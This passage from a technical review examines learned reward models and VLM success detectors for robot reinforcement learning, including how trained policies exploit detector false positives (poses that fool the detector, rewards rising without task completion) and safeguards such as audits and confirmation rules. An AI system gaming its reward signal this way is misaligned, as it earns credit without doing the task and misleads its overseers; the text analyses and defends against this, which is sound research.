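Bayes' rule shows what the ratio means:

log (w⁺/w⁻) = log [P(success | s, a) / P(failure | s, a)] − log [P(success) / P(failure)]

So the bonus is positive when success is more likely from this state and action than it was across all recorded episodes. Without the clip, a policy's expected bonus over an episode is

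λ Σₕ [KL(w^π ‖ w⁻) − KL(w^π ‖ w⁺)]

where h runs over time steps and w^π is how often the policy π visits each state and action. Training therefore moves the policy's visits towards those of the successes and away from those of the failures.

### When the best policy stays the same

Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes this combined reward also maximizes the chance of success. The theorem holds for every positive λ and β and for any set of earlier episodes. It assumes that the states and actions are countable and that each action has a fixed result, although the starting state can be random. It also uses exact visit counts for each time step in episodes of a fixed length.

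The proof works backwards from the time limit. Once the robot has made success impossible, it can only visit states that no successful episode visited at the same step. If a successful episode had visited one of them, repeating its actions from there would lead to success again. Every remaining step therefore earns −λβ, the lowest possible bonus. A robot that goes on to succeed gets at least −λβ per step plus the completion reward of 1. At the last step where success is still possible, succeeding therefore earns at least 1 more than failing, regardless of the bonuses already collected.

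Under this argument, the dense reward can be very large. In the LIBERO experiments, λ was 0.05 and β was 20, so a single step could earn a bonus of up to 1, as much as completing the task. A bonus that large requires a ratio of nearly 500 million, but even a ratio of 20 gives about 0.15 per step, or more than 1 over seven steps.

The time limit matters too. Without one, if the reward stopped at success, a robot could earn 0.15 per step by holding the handle, for a discounted total of 15 at γ = 0.99, and it would never reach a last step at which it had to pull.

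With chance involved, the theorem can fail even with a time limit. Suppose that half of all recorded episodes succeeded, and that the robot can open the drawer in one of two ways. Hooking the handle works 55% of the time, and the first touch settles whether it will. Gripping works 60% of the time, but the outcome stays uncertain until a final pull 50 steps later. With the LIBERO settings and exact counts, the expected returns over those 50 steps are:

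| Method | Chance of success | Expected bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | 55% | 50 × (0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 1) = 5.0 | 5.55 |
| Grip | 60% | 50 × 0.05 × log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 1.0 | 1.61 |

The optimizer would choose the hook, although it succeeds less often. When the outcome becomes certain early, successful attempts earn large bonuses and failed ones incur equally large penalties. The hook succeeds slightly more often than it fails, so the bonuses outweigh the penalties. Tsao and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is that it assumes predictable results, and a gripper that sometimes slips violates that assumption.

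### Faster learning in simulation and on a real arm

The method learned quickly despite these gaps. Tsao and colleagues tested it on 16 kitchen tasks from LIBERO, where the starting policy succeeded between 1% and 55% of the time. They used two training algorithms, DSRL and one that learns small corrections to the policy's actions. The final success rate averaged more than 80% in every kitchen scene, and the method learned faster than training on completion alone did. On three tasks in RoboCasa, another kitchen simulator, it reached about 90% success, while the other methods didn't improve.

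The new reward roughly halved the practice π₀ needed to reach 90% success on four tasks where it initially succeeded 10–30% of the time. With this reward, a real WidowX arm also learned to put corn in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, while a person indicated when each task was complete. All three policies exceeded 80% success over 20 trials. With the completion reward alone, the arm failed to improve on the corn and drawer tasks.

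To test whether updating the set of successes helps, Tsao and colleagues ran a version that used successful episodes from the first 20 attempts as the only positive examples and treated everything the robot did later as negative, including new successes. This version did worse on LIBERO, as one would expect from the false negatives in adversarial imitation. When the robot started from scratch with 200 demonstrations, ordinary adversarial imitation did just as well as the method with completion labels. Tsao and colleagues suspect that the labels made little difference because nearly all of the robot's early attempts were failures anyway.

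When the researchers mixed successful episodes into the negative examples, the robot learned more slowly, and the slowdown grew with the share of successes. This supports the argument that a reward model needs examples of failure, which here come from the policy that the reward is training.

The method still needs a first success before it can guide the robot, because the discriminator has no positive examples until then. For a task with a 1% success rate, 20 initial attempts have only about an 18% chance of including a success.

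A less obvious weakness is that the dense reward can promote side effects. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, the robot often opened both drawers, and the program counted this as a success. Suppose the upper drawer is open at step 30 in half of the successful episodes but only a fifth of the failures. The ratio is 2.5, so the dense reward gives the robot a bonus for opening the wrong drawer on its way to the right one. A plain completion reward would neither reward nor penalize opening the wrong drawer. The theorem doesn't rule out this side effect, because its guarantee covers only what the completion signal measures.

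Tsao and colleagues give one encouraging example, in which a robot had to put a bowl on a plate. Their reward favoured approaching the bowl and penalized moving towards an irrelevant drawer. But their main results are success rates and learning curves, which don't count wrong-object failures or side effects. High measured success does rule out the most serious potential problem with the dense term, that the robot would collect bonuses instead of finishing the task.

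### Subtask labels as the true reward

Real workspaces often have no signal that shows which subtask the robot has reached. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, therefore use subtask labels only while training the reward function. Their method, REDS, learns from demonstration videos in which a program or a person has labeled the current subtask in every frame. For attaching a table leg, the subtasks include picking up the leg, inserting it and screwing it in.

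The reward model has to infer the subtask from the last few camera images. It compares a numerical summary of the images with summaries of the written subtask descriptions and picks the closest match. It then outputs a reward for that subtask. Three objectives train it together:

- the reward should follow the subtask number
- within a demonstration, later frames should earn more than earlier ones
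- the images should match the description of the correct subtask

For the first objective, Kim and colleagues use the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. After a step that removes potential-based shaping, the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Because the rewards in REDS depend only on the state the robot reaches, the shaping step just subtracts an average, which a correlation ignores anyway. In effect, training makes the reward correlate with the subtask number.

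Kim and colleagues say that minimizing this distance guarantees an upper limit on regret relative to the subtask labels. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the labels are a proxy for the true reward. If the highest label covers the whole period in which the robot is screwing in the leg, a robot that starts screwing and then stops keeps the highest label without finishing the table.

Like average prediction error, the distance can stay small when the reward overrates a rare failure. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 frames, half with the middle drawer open (label 1) and half with it closed (label 0). If the model's only mistake is to score 1 on ten label-0 frames that show the upper drawer open, the correlation is 0.98 and the distance is only about 0.10.

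On videos not used for training, REDS had a distance of 0.07 from the subtask labels for the table-leg task. On four simulated Meta-World tasks, its distance from the hand-written rewards was 0.47 to 0.54, which corresponds to correlations of only about 0.42 to 0.56. It was closer than the other learned rewards in every case. The 0.07 is much lower partly because it measures agreement with the kind of label REDS was trained on.

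Robots trained on REDS outperformed those trained on other learned rewards on eight Meta-World tasks, and on some, such as opening a drawer, they also outperformed those trained on the hand-written reward. When a real robot practised attaching a table leg for 150 episodes with REDS, the average number of subtasks it completed rose from 1.10 to 2.45. With DrS, the average rose from 1.05 to 1.10, but the comparison put DrS at a disadvantage. DrS normally updates its discriminators during practice, but Kim and colleagues trained them only on recorded data to avoid unsafe behaviour.

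The main risk in REDS is that the subtask detector can be wrong while the robot is training. Kim and colleagues report that it has difficulty detecting small visual changes, such as whether the leg is turning as the robot screws it in. They add a small bonus to the match for earlier subtasks, so the detector needs clearer evidence before it moves on. This should reduce false positives. They also retrain the reward on failed attempts from a first round of training, marking a subtask as failed when the images match its description too poorly. This retraining improved the final policies.

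However, the failure labels come from the model's own matches, except for some that people corrected in the table-leg experiment. A confident false match could therefore go back into the training data as progress. Kim and colleagues measured the EPIC distance on rollouts from a policy trained on demonstrations, so that measurement doesn't show whether policies trained on REDS learned to exploit such errors.

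### Adding a progress score to the success signal

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept the completion reward unchanged and supplemented it with a separately trained progress model. The model, also called DenseReward, is a VLM that takes the instruction, the current image and two earlier images, and outputs a progress score between 0 and 1.

To get realistic failures, Fang and colleagues staged them in a simulator. They made the gripper miss by shifting its target, turned off collision avoidance so the arm hit things, and twisted the gripper in transit so the object fell. A program checked that the intended failure had occurred and labeled each frame with a score that falls after a mistake. These videos contain slips and collisions that clipped or rewound demonstrations lack.

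The full dataset has 26,579 episodes from simulators and real robots. Training without the failures raised the model's average error from 0.081 to 0.131, although the test labels follow the same scoring rules as the training labels. The staged failures include collisions, misses, drops and jerky movements, but there is no category for handling the wrong object. The model may therefore have little protection against that failure, which caused trouble at the drawers.

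In the LIBERO experiments, π₀ carried out its movements in groups of five steps, and the model gave one score after each group. The reward was

r = r_sim + (C/T_max) r_model

where r_sim is the simulator's success reward, C is 5 and T_max is the maximum number of steps in an attempt. With a limit of 300 steps, each score has a weight of 1/60 and there are at most 60 scores. The dense reward therefore adds up to at most 1, the same as the reward for success.

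If we ignore discounting, this choice prevents any failed attempt from earning more than a successful one. It also corresponds to w = 1 in the drawer example at the start of this section, where optimization favored policy B despite its lower success rate. Whether the same thing happens on LIBERO depends on how highly the model scores the robot's failures, which the formula doesn't determine.

Fang and colleagues evaluated each saved policy over 500 trials and describe the LIBERO results as competitive with or better than those from training on the success reward alone. These results are weaker evidence for the dense reward than the large gains Tsao and colleagues report, but π₀ had already trained on LIBERO demonstrations, which may have reduced the need for extra guidance.

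The experiments on a real Franka arm used a different combination. Each group of movements earned the progress score minus 1, and the penalty of 1 was removed on the final step if the robot succeeded. A robot that waits at a progress score of 0.9 therefore loses only 0.1 per group of movements instead of 1, so the progress score cancels nine tenths of the penalty that encourages it to finish. Since the score never exceeds 1, waiting still can't earn a positive reward.

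After training with the progress score, the success rate for stacking cups was 80%, compared with 60% without it. For putting a ball in a basket, the rates were 70% and 40%. Each figure comes from ten trials. If the two ball policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. As in the other studies, Fang and colleagues measured success but didn't check which failures became more common.

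### Switching to completion alone

An engineer can also remove the dense reward partway through training. Dense2Sparse, an early example from 2020, trains a robot arm on a dense reward first and then switches to a sparse one. This is meant to speed up learning at the start without letting noise in the dense reward affect the final policy.

After the switch, the robot no longer earns reward by exploiting errors in the dense reward, but it still has the habits it learned from them. Suppose the dense phase ends with policy B from the first table, which opens the right drawer in 40% of attempts and the wrong one in 50%. With β = 0.5, the reweighting rule from the drawer experiment gives each success a multiplier of e² ≈ 7.4 and each failure a multiplier of 1. The success rate rises to about 83%, and wrong-object failures fall to 14%.

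If the dense phase had instead left the robot succeeding only 1% of the time, the same amount of training would raise that to just 7%. The robot would again have to wait for rare successes, and it would also have a well-practised habit of opening the wrong drawer. An engineer should therefore use the measured success rate to decide when to switch, because the dense score could be high in both cases.

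## When task completion is itself judged by a learned model

Outside simulation, engineers often cannot measure success directly. They film each attempt, and a success detector labels the video a success or a failure. A robot trained on those labels can earn its reward by completing the task or by producing images that the detector mistakes for completion.

### Classifiers trained on pictures of success

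*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes an early case in which a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the camera image showed success. The robot learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that raised the estimate to 1.0 without solving the task. The classifier's training set contained no failures of that kind. Singh argues that the failures in the training set would have to cover every situation the robot could reach, which would make them hard to collect.

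VICE (variational inverse control with events), a 2018 method, collects the failures automatically. It starts with an untrained classifier and an untrained policy, then alternates between training the policy to raise the classifier's score and training the classifier to separate the user's success images from images that the policy produced. If the robot finds an arm movement that scores highly without completing the task, images of that movement soon become negative examples. VICE needs only images of the finished task, so the robot can find its own way of doing it.

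However, the method needs thousands of success images. It also counts the robot's own successes as negatives, which creates the same false negatives as in adversarial imitation.

Its successor, VICE-RAQ, uses the classifier's probability estimates to pick a few images from the robot's practice, and a person labels each one as a success or a failure. These labels can correct false positives and keep the classifier from learning to reject real successes.

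Real robots learned three tasks in one to four hours each, using about 80 success images at the start and 25 to 75 labels during training. Pushing a mug onto a coaster took 25 labels and slightly over an hour. Putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf and draping a cloth over a box each took fewer than 75 labels and less than four hours. A hand-written reward for moving the gripper towards its goal position failed on the cloth task because the robot moved in a straight line, and no straight path drapes the cloth.

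Singh's results show that a little human labeling can be enough to train a robot, but they don't include the finished policies' success rates on these tasks or how many false positives remained.

### Rising rewards without an assembled nut

VLMs can judge success without any task-specific images, but policies can exploit them too. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B as a success detector. The model received the task instruction and five frames from an attempt, and answered 1 for success or 0 for failure.

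A simulated robot trained on a nut-assembly task from Meta-World, with the detector's answer as the reward at every step. Over five training runs, the reward rose but the robot never completed the task.

The detector's errors on recorded demonstrations help explain this. It classified 5.3% of unfinished clips as successes, but only 0.6% of finished ones. The average reward was therefore about nine times as high for an unfinished state as for a finished one. Many of the false positives came early, when the robot had only picked up the nut.

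Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, searches for a better instruction while leaving the VLM unchanged. It needs 3 to 10 successful demonstrations, with a label at each step for whether the task is complete. The program makes a clip ending at each step and runs the detector on every clip, so a 100-step demonstration yields 100 clips.

A second VLM then receives the current instruction, the detector's error rates, a labeled demonstration and five misclassified clips. It writes a new instruction, which the program keeps if it improves this score:

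TNR + 0.01 × TPR

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the detector correctly rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The program repeats this step 100 times. It also runs ten separate searches, each lasting 1.5 to 4 hours, and uses the best instruction throughout the robot's training.

The weight of 0.01 penalizes false positives very heavily. An instruction that makes the detector reject every clip scores 1.00, while one that makes it accept every finished clip and 2% of unfinished ones scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, so the search ranks the useless instruction higher. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovers once it reaches an instruction that rejects everything, so they run several searches.

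The best instructions changed the detector's answers as follows:

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly, Meta-World | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pulling with a stick, Meta-World | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Picking and placing a can, RoboMimic | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Square nut, RoboMimic | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

RoboMimic is another set of simulated manipulation tasks. The new instructions describe what objects look like, list visible conditions for success and specify what to ignore. Some work even though they describe the scene incorrectly. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM perceives it that way. An engineer therefore can't tell whether an instruction will work just by reading it.

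The zeros in the table are limited evidence of reliability because they come from the same clips that the search used, taken from only three demonstrations per task. The negative examples are unfinished parts of successful attempts, as in RoboReward's clipped videos, so they include no wrong objects or strange arm movements. The instruction also stays fixed during training, so the search can't correct new errors that the policy exposes.

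### Training on the improved detector

In the main experiments, the robot received the detector's verdict only at the end of each attempt. On four Meta-World tasks, robots trained on the simulator's own success signal peaked at about 60–80% success. Robots trained on RoboReward, or on RoboCLIP, which compares an attempt with a demonstration video, didn't succeed at any of the four tasks. The detector with its original instructions worked on some tasks, but far less well than the simulator's signal.

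The optimized instructions raised success by up to 40%. On pushing a coffee mug, the result approached that of training on the simulator's signal. Success also improved on both RoboMimic tasks. With a second learning algorithm, the new instructions did at least as well as the originals on the two tasks tested.

Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a Franka arm to put a lid on a pot. After around 100 attempts, the policy trained with Demo2Reward succeeded about as often as one trained on a hand-written success condition, and 20% more often than one trained with the original instruction. These results are averages over three runs on one task.

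The hand-written condition checked whether the gripper was within a few centimetres of a target position. The robot started each attempt with the lid already in its gripper, so this was a reasonable test as long as the lid stayed in place. The check could have missed a lid that slipped or tilted.

### Why false positives usually do more harm

In both RoboMimic tasks, the policies improved even though the optimized instruction made the detector miss more real successes. On the square-nut task, the detector missed most successful clips before the change and 93% of them afterwards. Eliminating its 1.4% false-positive rate seems to have helped the policy more than the additional missed successes hurt it.

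This result fits the argument in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang et al., 2024) that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Suppose a robot is being trained to open a middle drawer. If the detector never accepts a failure but recognizes success only when the drawer's handle is visible, the robot can get the highest reward by opening the drawer with the handle in view, which still completes the task. If the detector recognizes every success but also accepts an open upper drawer, the robot can get the highest reward without ever completing the task.

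False positives are also a bigger problem when success is rare. If a robot succeeds in 100 of 10,000 attempts, a detector that accepts every success and 2% of failures gives 100 correct rewards and 198 false ones. A detector that misses half the successes but accepts no failures gives only 50 rewards, all correct.

The difference depends partly on whether the robot can control the errors. Write p for the robot's success rate, a for the share of successes that the detector accepts and b for the share of failures it accepts. If the errors are random, the average reward per attempt is

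pa + (1 − p)b = b + (a − b)p

The reward still rises with the success rate as long as a is greater than b. Lowering a by 10 points weakens the incentive to succeed as much as raising b by 10 points. But real errors often depend on what the robot does, and training can then make the accepted failures more common, while missed successes mostly lead the robot to succeed in ways the detector recognizes.

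False negatives can still stop a robot from learning. With the original instruction for pulling with a stick, the detector rejected every clip of the completed task, so even a perfect policy might have earned no reward. In the square-nut task, the detector recognized 6.7% of successes. At that rate, a robot that succeeds in 10% of attempts would earn a reward about once every 150 attempts. Algorithms that discourage low-scoring attempts may also push the robot away from successes that the detector missed.

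The evidence for this asymmetry is limited. Gumbsch and colleagues describe the role of false positives as a hypothesis, and the new instructions changed both kinds of error on several tasks. A cleaner test would add each kind of error to a measured completion signal at a known rate and train policies on the results.

### What a 2% error rate means over a whole attempt

A detector that wrongly accepts only 2% of frames showing an unfinished task can still be a poor success signal if it runs on every frame. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 such frames is about 87%. To keep this chance below 5%, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per frame.

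The harm from the detector's errors depends on when the program uses its output. The table compares the average total reward, without discounting, of three robots over attempts of up to 100 frames. The first robot never moves, the second reaches a pose at frame 30 that the detector always wrongly accepts as completion, and the third completes the task at frame 60. The detector accepts every frame in which the task is finished, and has an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting any other frame.

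| Use of the verdict | Never moves | Fools the detector from frame 30 | Completes the task at frame 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last frame only | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| First detected success ends the attempt | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Every detected success earns a reward | 2 | 72 | 42 |

When the first detection ends the attempt, a motionless robot earns 87% as much reward as one that can do the task. The competent robot gets through the first 59 frames without a false detection in only 30% of attempts. In the other 70%, the program stops it early and records a false success. With discounting, the pose that fools the detector also earns more than completing the task, because the reward comes sooner.

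Checking only the last frame greatly reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't help when a pose fools the detector and the robot can hold it until the end. Rewarding every frame separates a motionless robot from a competent one quite well, but it gives such a pose the largest advantage. This may have made the exploitation worse in the nut-assembly example, where the robot could collect rewards at every step.

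Errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, because the images look almost the same. If errors come in blocks of ten frames, a 100-frame attempt has only about ten independent chances of a false success, and the probability of at least one falls to about 18%. If all the frames in an attempt are right or wrong together, the probability is 2%.

Correlated errors can therefore look harmless before training, even though they often have a common cause that the robot can reproduce, such as holding the nut in a particular place. If an untrained robot spends 2% of its time in that state and the detector always accepts it, the measured false-positive rate is about 2%. A policy that learns to go there in every attempt raises the rate of false successes to 100%, although the detector hasn't changed.

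### How well current detectors recognize success

The accuracy of current failure detectors depends heavily on the task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested VLMs on 2,197 robot attempts from 12 real-world and two simulated datasets. The models detected failures well when visible object motion determined the outcome, but performed close to chance when success depended on whether two parts had made contact.

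On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing gives 0.50. A detector that accepts 90% of successes and 70% of failures scores 0.60, but so does one that accepts 20% of successes and no failures, which would be much safer as a reward.

Navasardyan and colleagues also found a systematic bias towards predicting success when the evidence was ambiguous. Models further trained to detect robot failures did worse than their base versions and worse than all but the smallest general-purpose VLM.

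Demo2Reward's square-nut result shows that balanced accuracy can be a misleading guide to training. The optimized instruction trained a better policy than the original, even though its balanced accuracy on the recorded clips was lower (0.53 versus 0.66).

Other tests give more favourable results. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, score a video by the logarithm of the probability that a VLM answers "True" when asked whether the robot completed the named task. For success detection, they combine two quantities:

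- how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" grows between the first three and last three sampled points in the video
- how strongly it prefers "Yes" to "No" when asked about the whole video

The test covered 150 successful and 129 failed attempts by real robot arms. The AUROC was .965 with a 32-billion-parameter VLM and .939 with a smaller one, compared with .930 for Robometer.

TOPReward did much worse on the failures that Liang and colleagues selected for RRM-Bench-1K, scoring at least half of them as high as a typical success. Those videos included convincing motions that didn't have the required effect, and Liang and colleagues used TOPReward's basic score rather than the combination above. A high AUROC on one set of failures doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate on another.

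The score threshold must also suit the model and task. On successful attempts with the correct instruction, the average log probability was −1.68, or a probability of about 19%. With instructions from other tasks, it fell to −5.04, or about 0.6%. A threshold of 50% could therefore reject many real successes. Rescaling each video's scores from 0 to 1, as Chen and colleagues do for progress curves, would be worse for detecting success, because even a failed attempt would reach almost 1 at some point.

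### When a robot trains against the detector

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to judge task completion and tested it as a reward. The training data were recordings from 24 datasets of robots, people and simulations. This training raised accuracy only from 69.23% to 69.38%.

They then used PPO to improve a policy in ManiSkill3, a robot simulator, on tasks that the reward models hadn't trained on. These are the success rates after training on different rewards:

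| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Trained completion judge | 57.0% |
| Completion judge without additional training | 57.6% |
| Progress model by Wu and colleagues | 58.9% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

Neither completion judge clearly improved the policy. Their gains of about one to two points are smaller than the spread between evaluation runs. Wu and colleagues also trained only one policy per reward, so the table can't show how much the results would vary across training runs.

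The policy performed worse after training with TOPReward than before, despite TOPReward's good results on recorded attempts. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiment used TOPReward as a repeated progress reward, not as a final success test. The policy experiment by Chen and colleagues also gave the robot no chance to search for the score's errors, because the robot never practised with the score as its reward. They instead used the score to give more weight to some steps of recorded demonstrations, and performance improved on all six real-robot tasks.

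In the ManiSkill3 experiment, the program ran each reward model every ten steps and repeated its output until the next check, so one false positive could earn ten rewards. Even so, training a policy doesn't always make a detector less accurate. The completion judge's AUROC rose from .660 on attempts by the starting policy to .795 on attempts by a policy after reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues attribute the increase to the trained policy reaching successful states more often.

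### Asking for confirmation

One simple safeguard is to require several positive verdicts in a row. If each frame has an independent 2% chance of a false positive, the chance of three in a row somewhere in 100 frames is about 0.08%, compared with 87% for at least one. But if the robot can hold a pose that always fools the detector, it will also pass the stricter test. Running the same detector again on the same images doesn't help either, because a VLM without random sampling normally gives the same answer.

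None of these detector studies trained policies with and without a confirmation rule. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Wu and colleagues, who used progress scores to choose which recordings a real robot should imitate. They scored up to ten frames from each recording and averaged the three highest scores, so that one bad frame would have less influence.

On a drawer task, averaging several frames raised success from 47% to 62% with the trained progress model. With the original VLM and the same averaging rule, success fell to 18%, so averaging doesn't make up for a model that consistently prefers the wrong recordings. On a task of pulling a tissue from a box, however, the original VLM did slightly better than the trained one, at 95% against 88%.

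A second detector might help if it makes different errors from the first. But Demo2Reward, RoboReward, the completion judge by Wu and colleagues and the best versions of TOPReward all use Qwen3-VL models. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained models or between a VLM and a sensor.

### Extra cameras and the option not to judge

A camera at a different angle can reveal an error that would persist with more frames from the original viewpoint, as the side view did for the simulated Fetch arm. Liang and colleagues tested several cameras on real recordings, but they measured whether models detected gains and losses of progress, not whether they detected final success.

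SOLE-R1 and all four versions of Robo-Dopamine improved with extra camera views. One Robo-Dopamine model's average F1 score for detecting gains and losses rose from .483 to .569, and SOLE-R1's rose from .506 to .548. All five models did better with three cameras and a poor main view than with one good view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one image, fell from .541 to .524. Extra cameras therefore help only if the model can combine their views.

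Sometimes no camera shows whether the task is complete. A detector should then be able to report that it can't tell. None of the interfaces that Liang and colleagues tested could do this. They name ProgressLM as the closest existing model, but its "unanswerable" response indicates that a video doesn't match the reference demonstration, not that the view needed to judge completion is missing.

An engineer who lets the completion model abstain also has to decide how to reward the attempts it abstains on. Excluding them from training lets the robot avoid being marked as a failure by blocking the camera. Treating them as failures removes that incentive but marks more successful attempts as failures. Having a person judge them would avoid both problems if there were few enough to check.

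### Auditing accepted attempts

A person can also look for reward hacking by auditing a random sample of the attempts that the detector accepted, since every false success is in that group. If 2% of accepted attempts are false successes, an audit of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one. If 20% are, the chance is 99.9%. Small audits are therefore better at finding an exploit that has become common than at showing that a detector is reliable.

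The engineer needs to repeat the audit during training, because a policy can learn an exploit after an earlier sample showed none. The auditor should also have more information than the detector had, ideally a view of the physical scene or from another camera. A person looking at the same misleading image may make the same mistake, as happened with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

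Random audits estimate how many accepted attempts actually failed, while the images VICE-RAQ selects are meant to improve the classifier. An engineer can use both, but should keep the selected images out of the error estimate because they aren't a representative sample. Catching false negatives also requires checking some rejected attempts.
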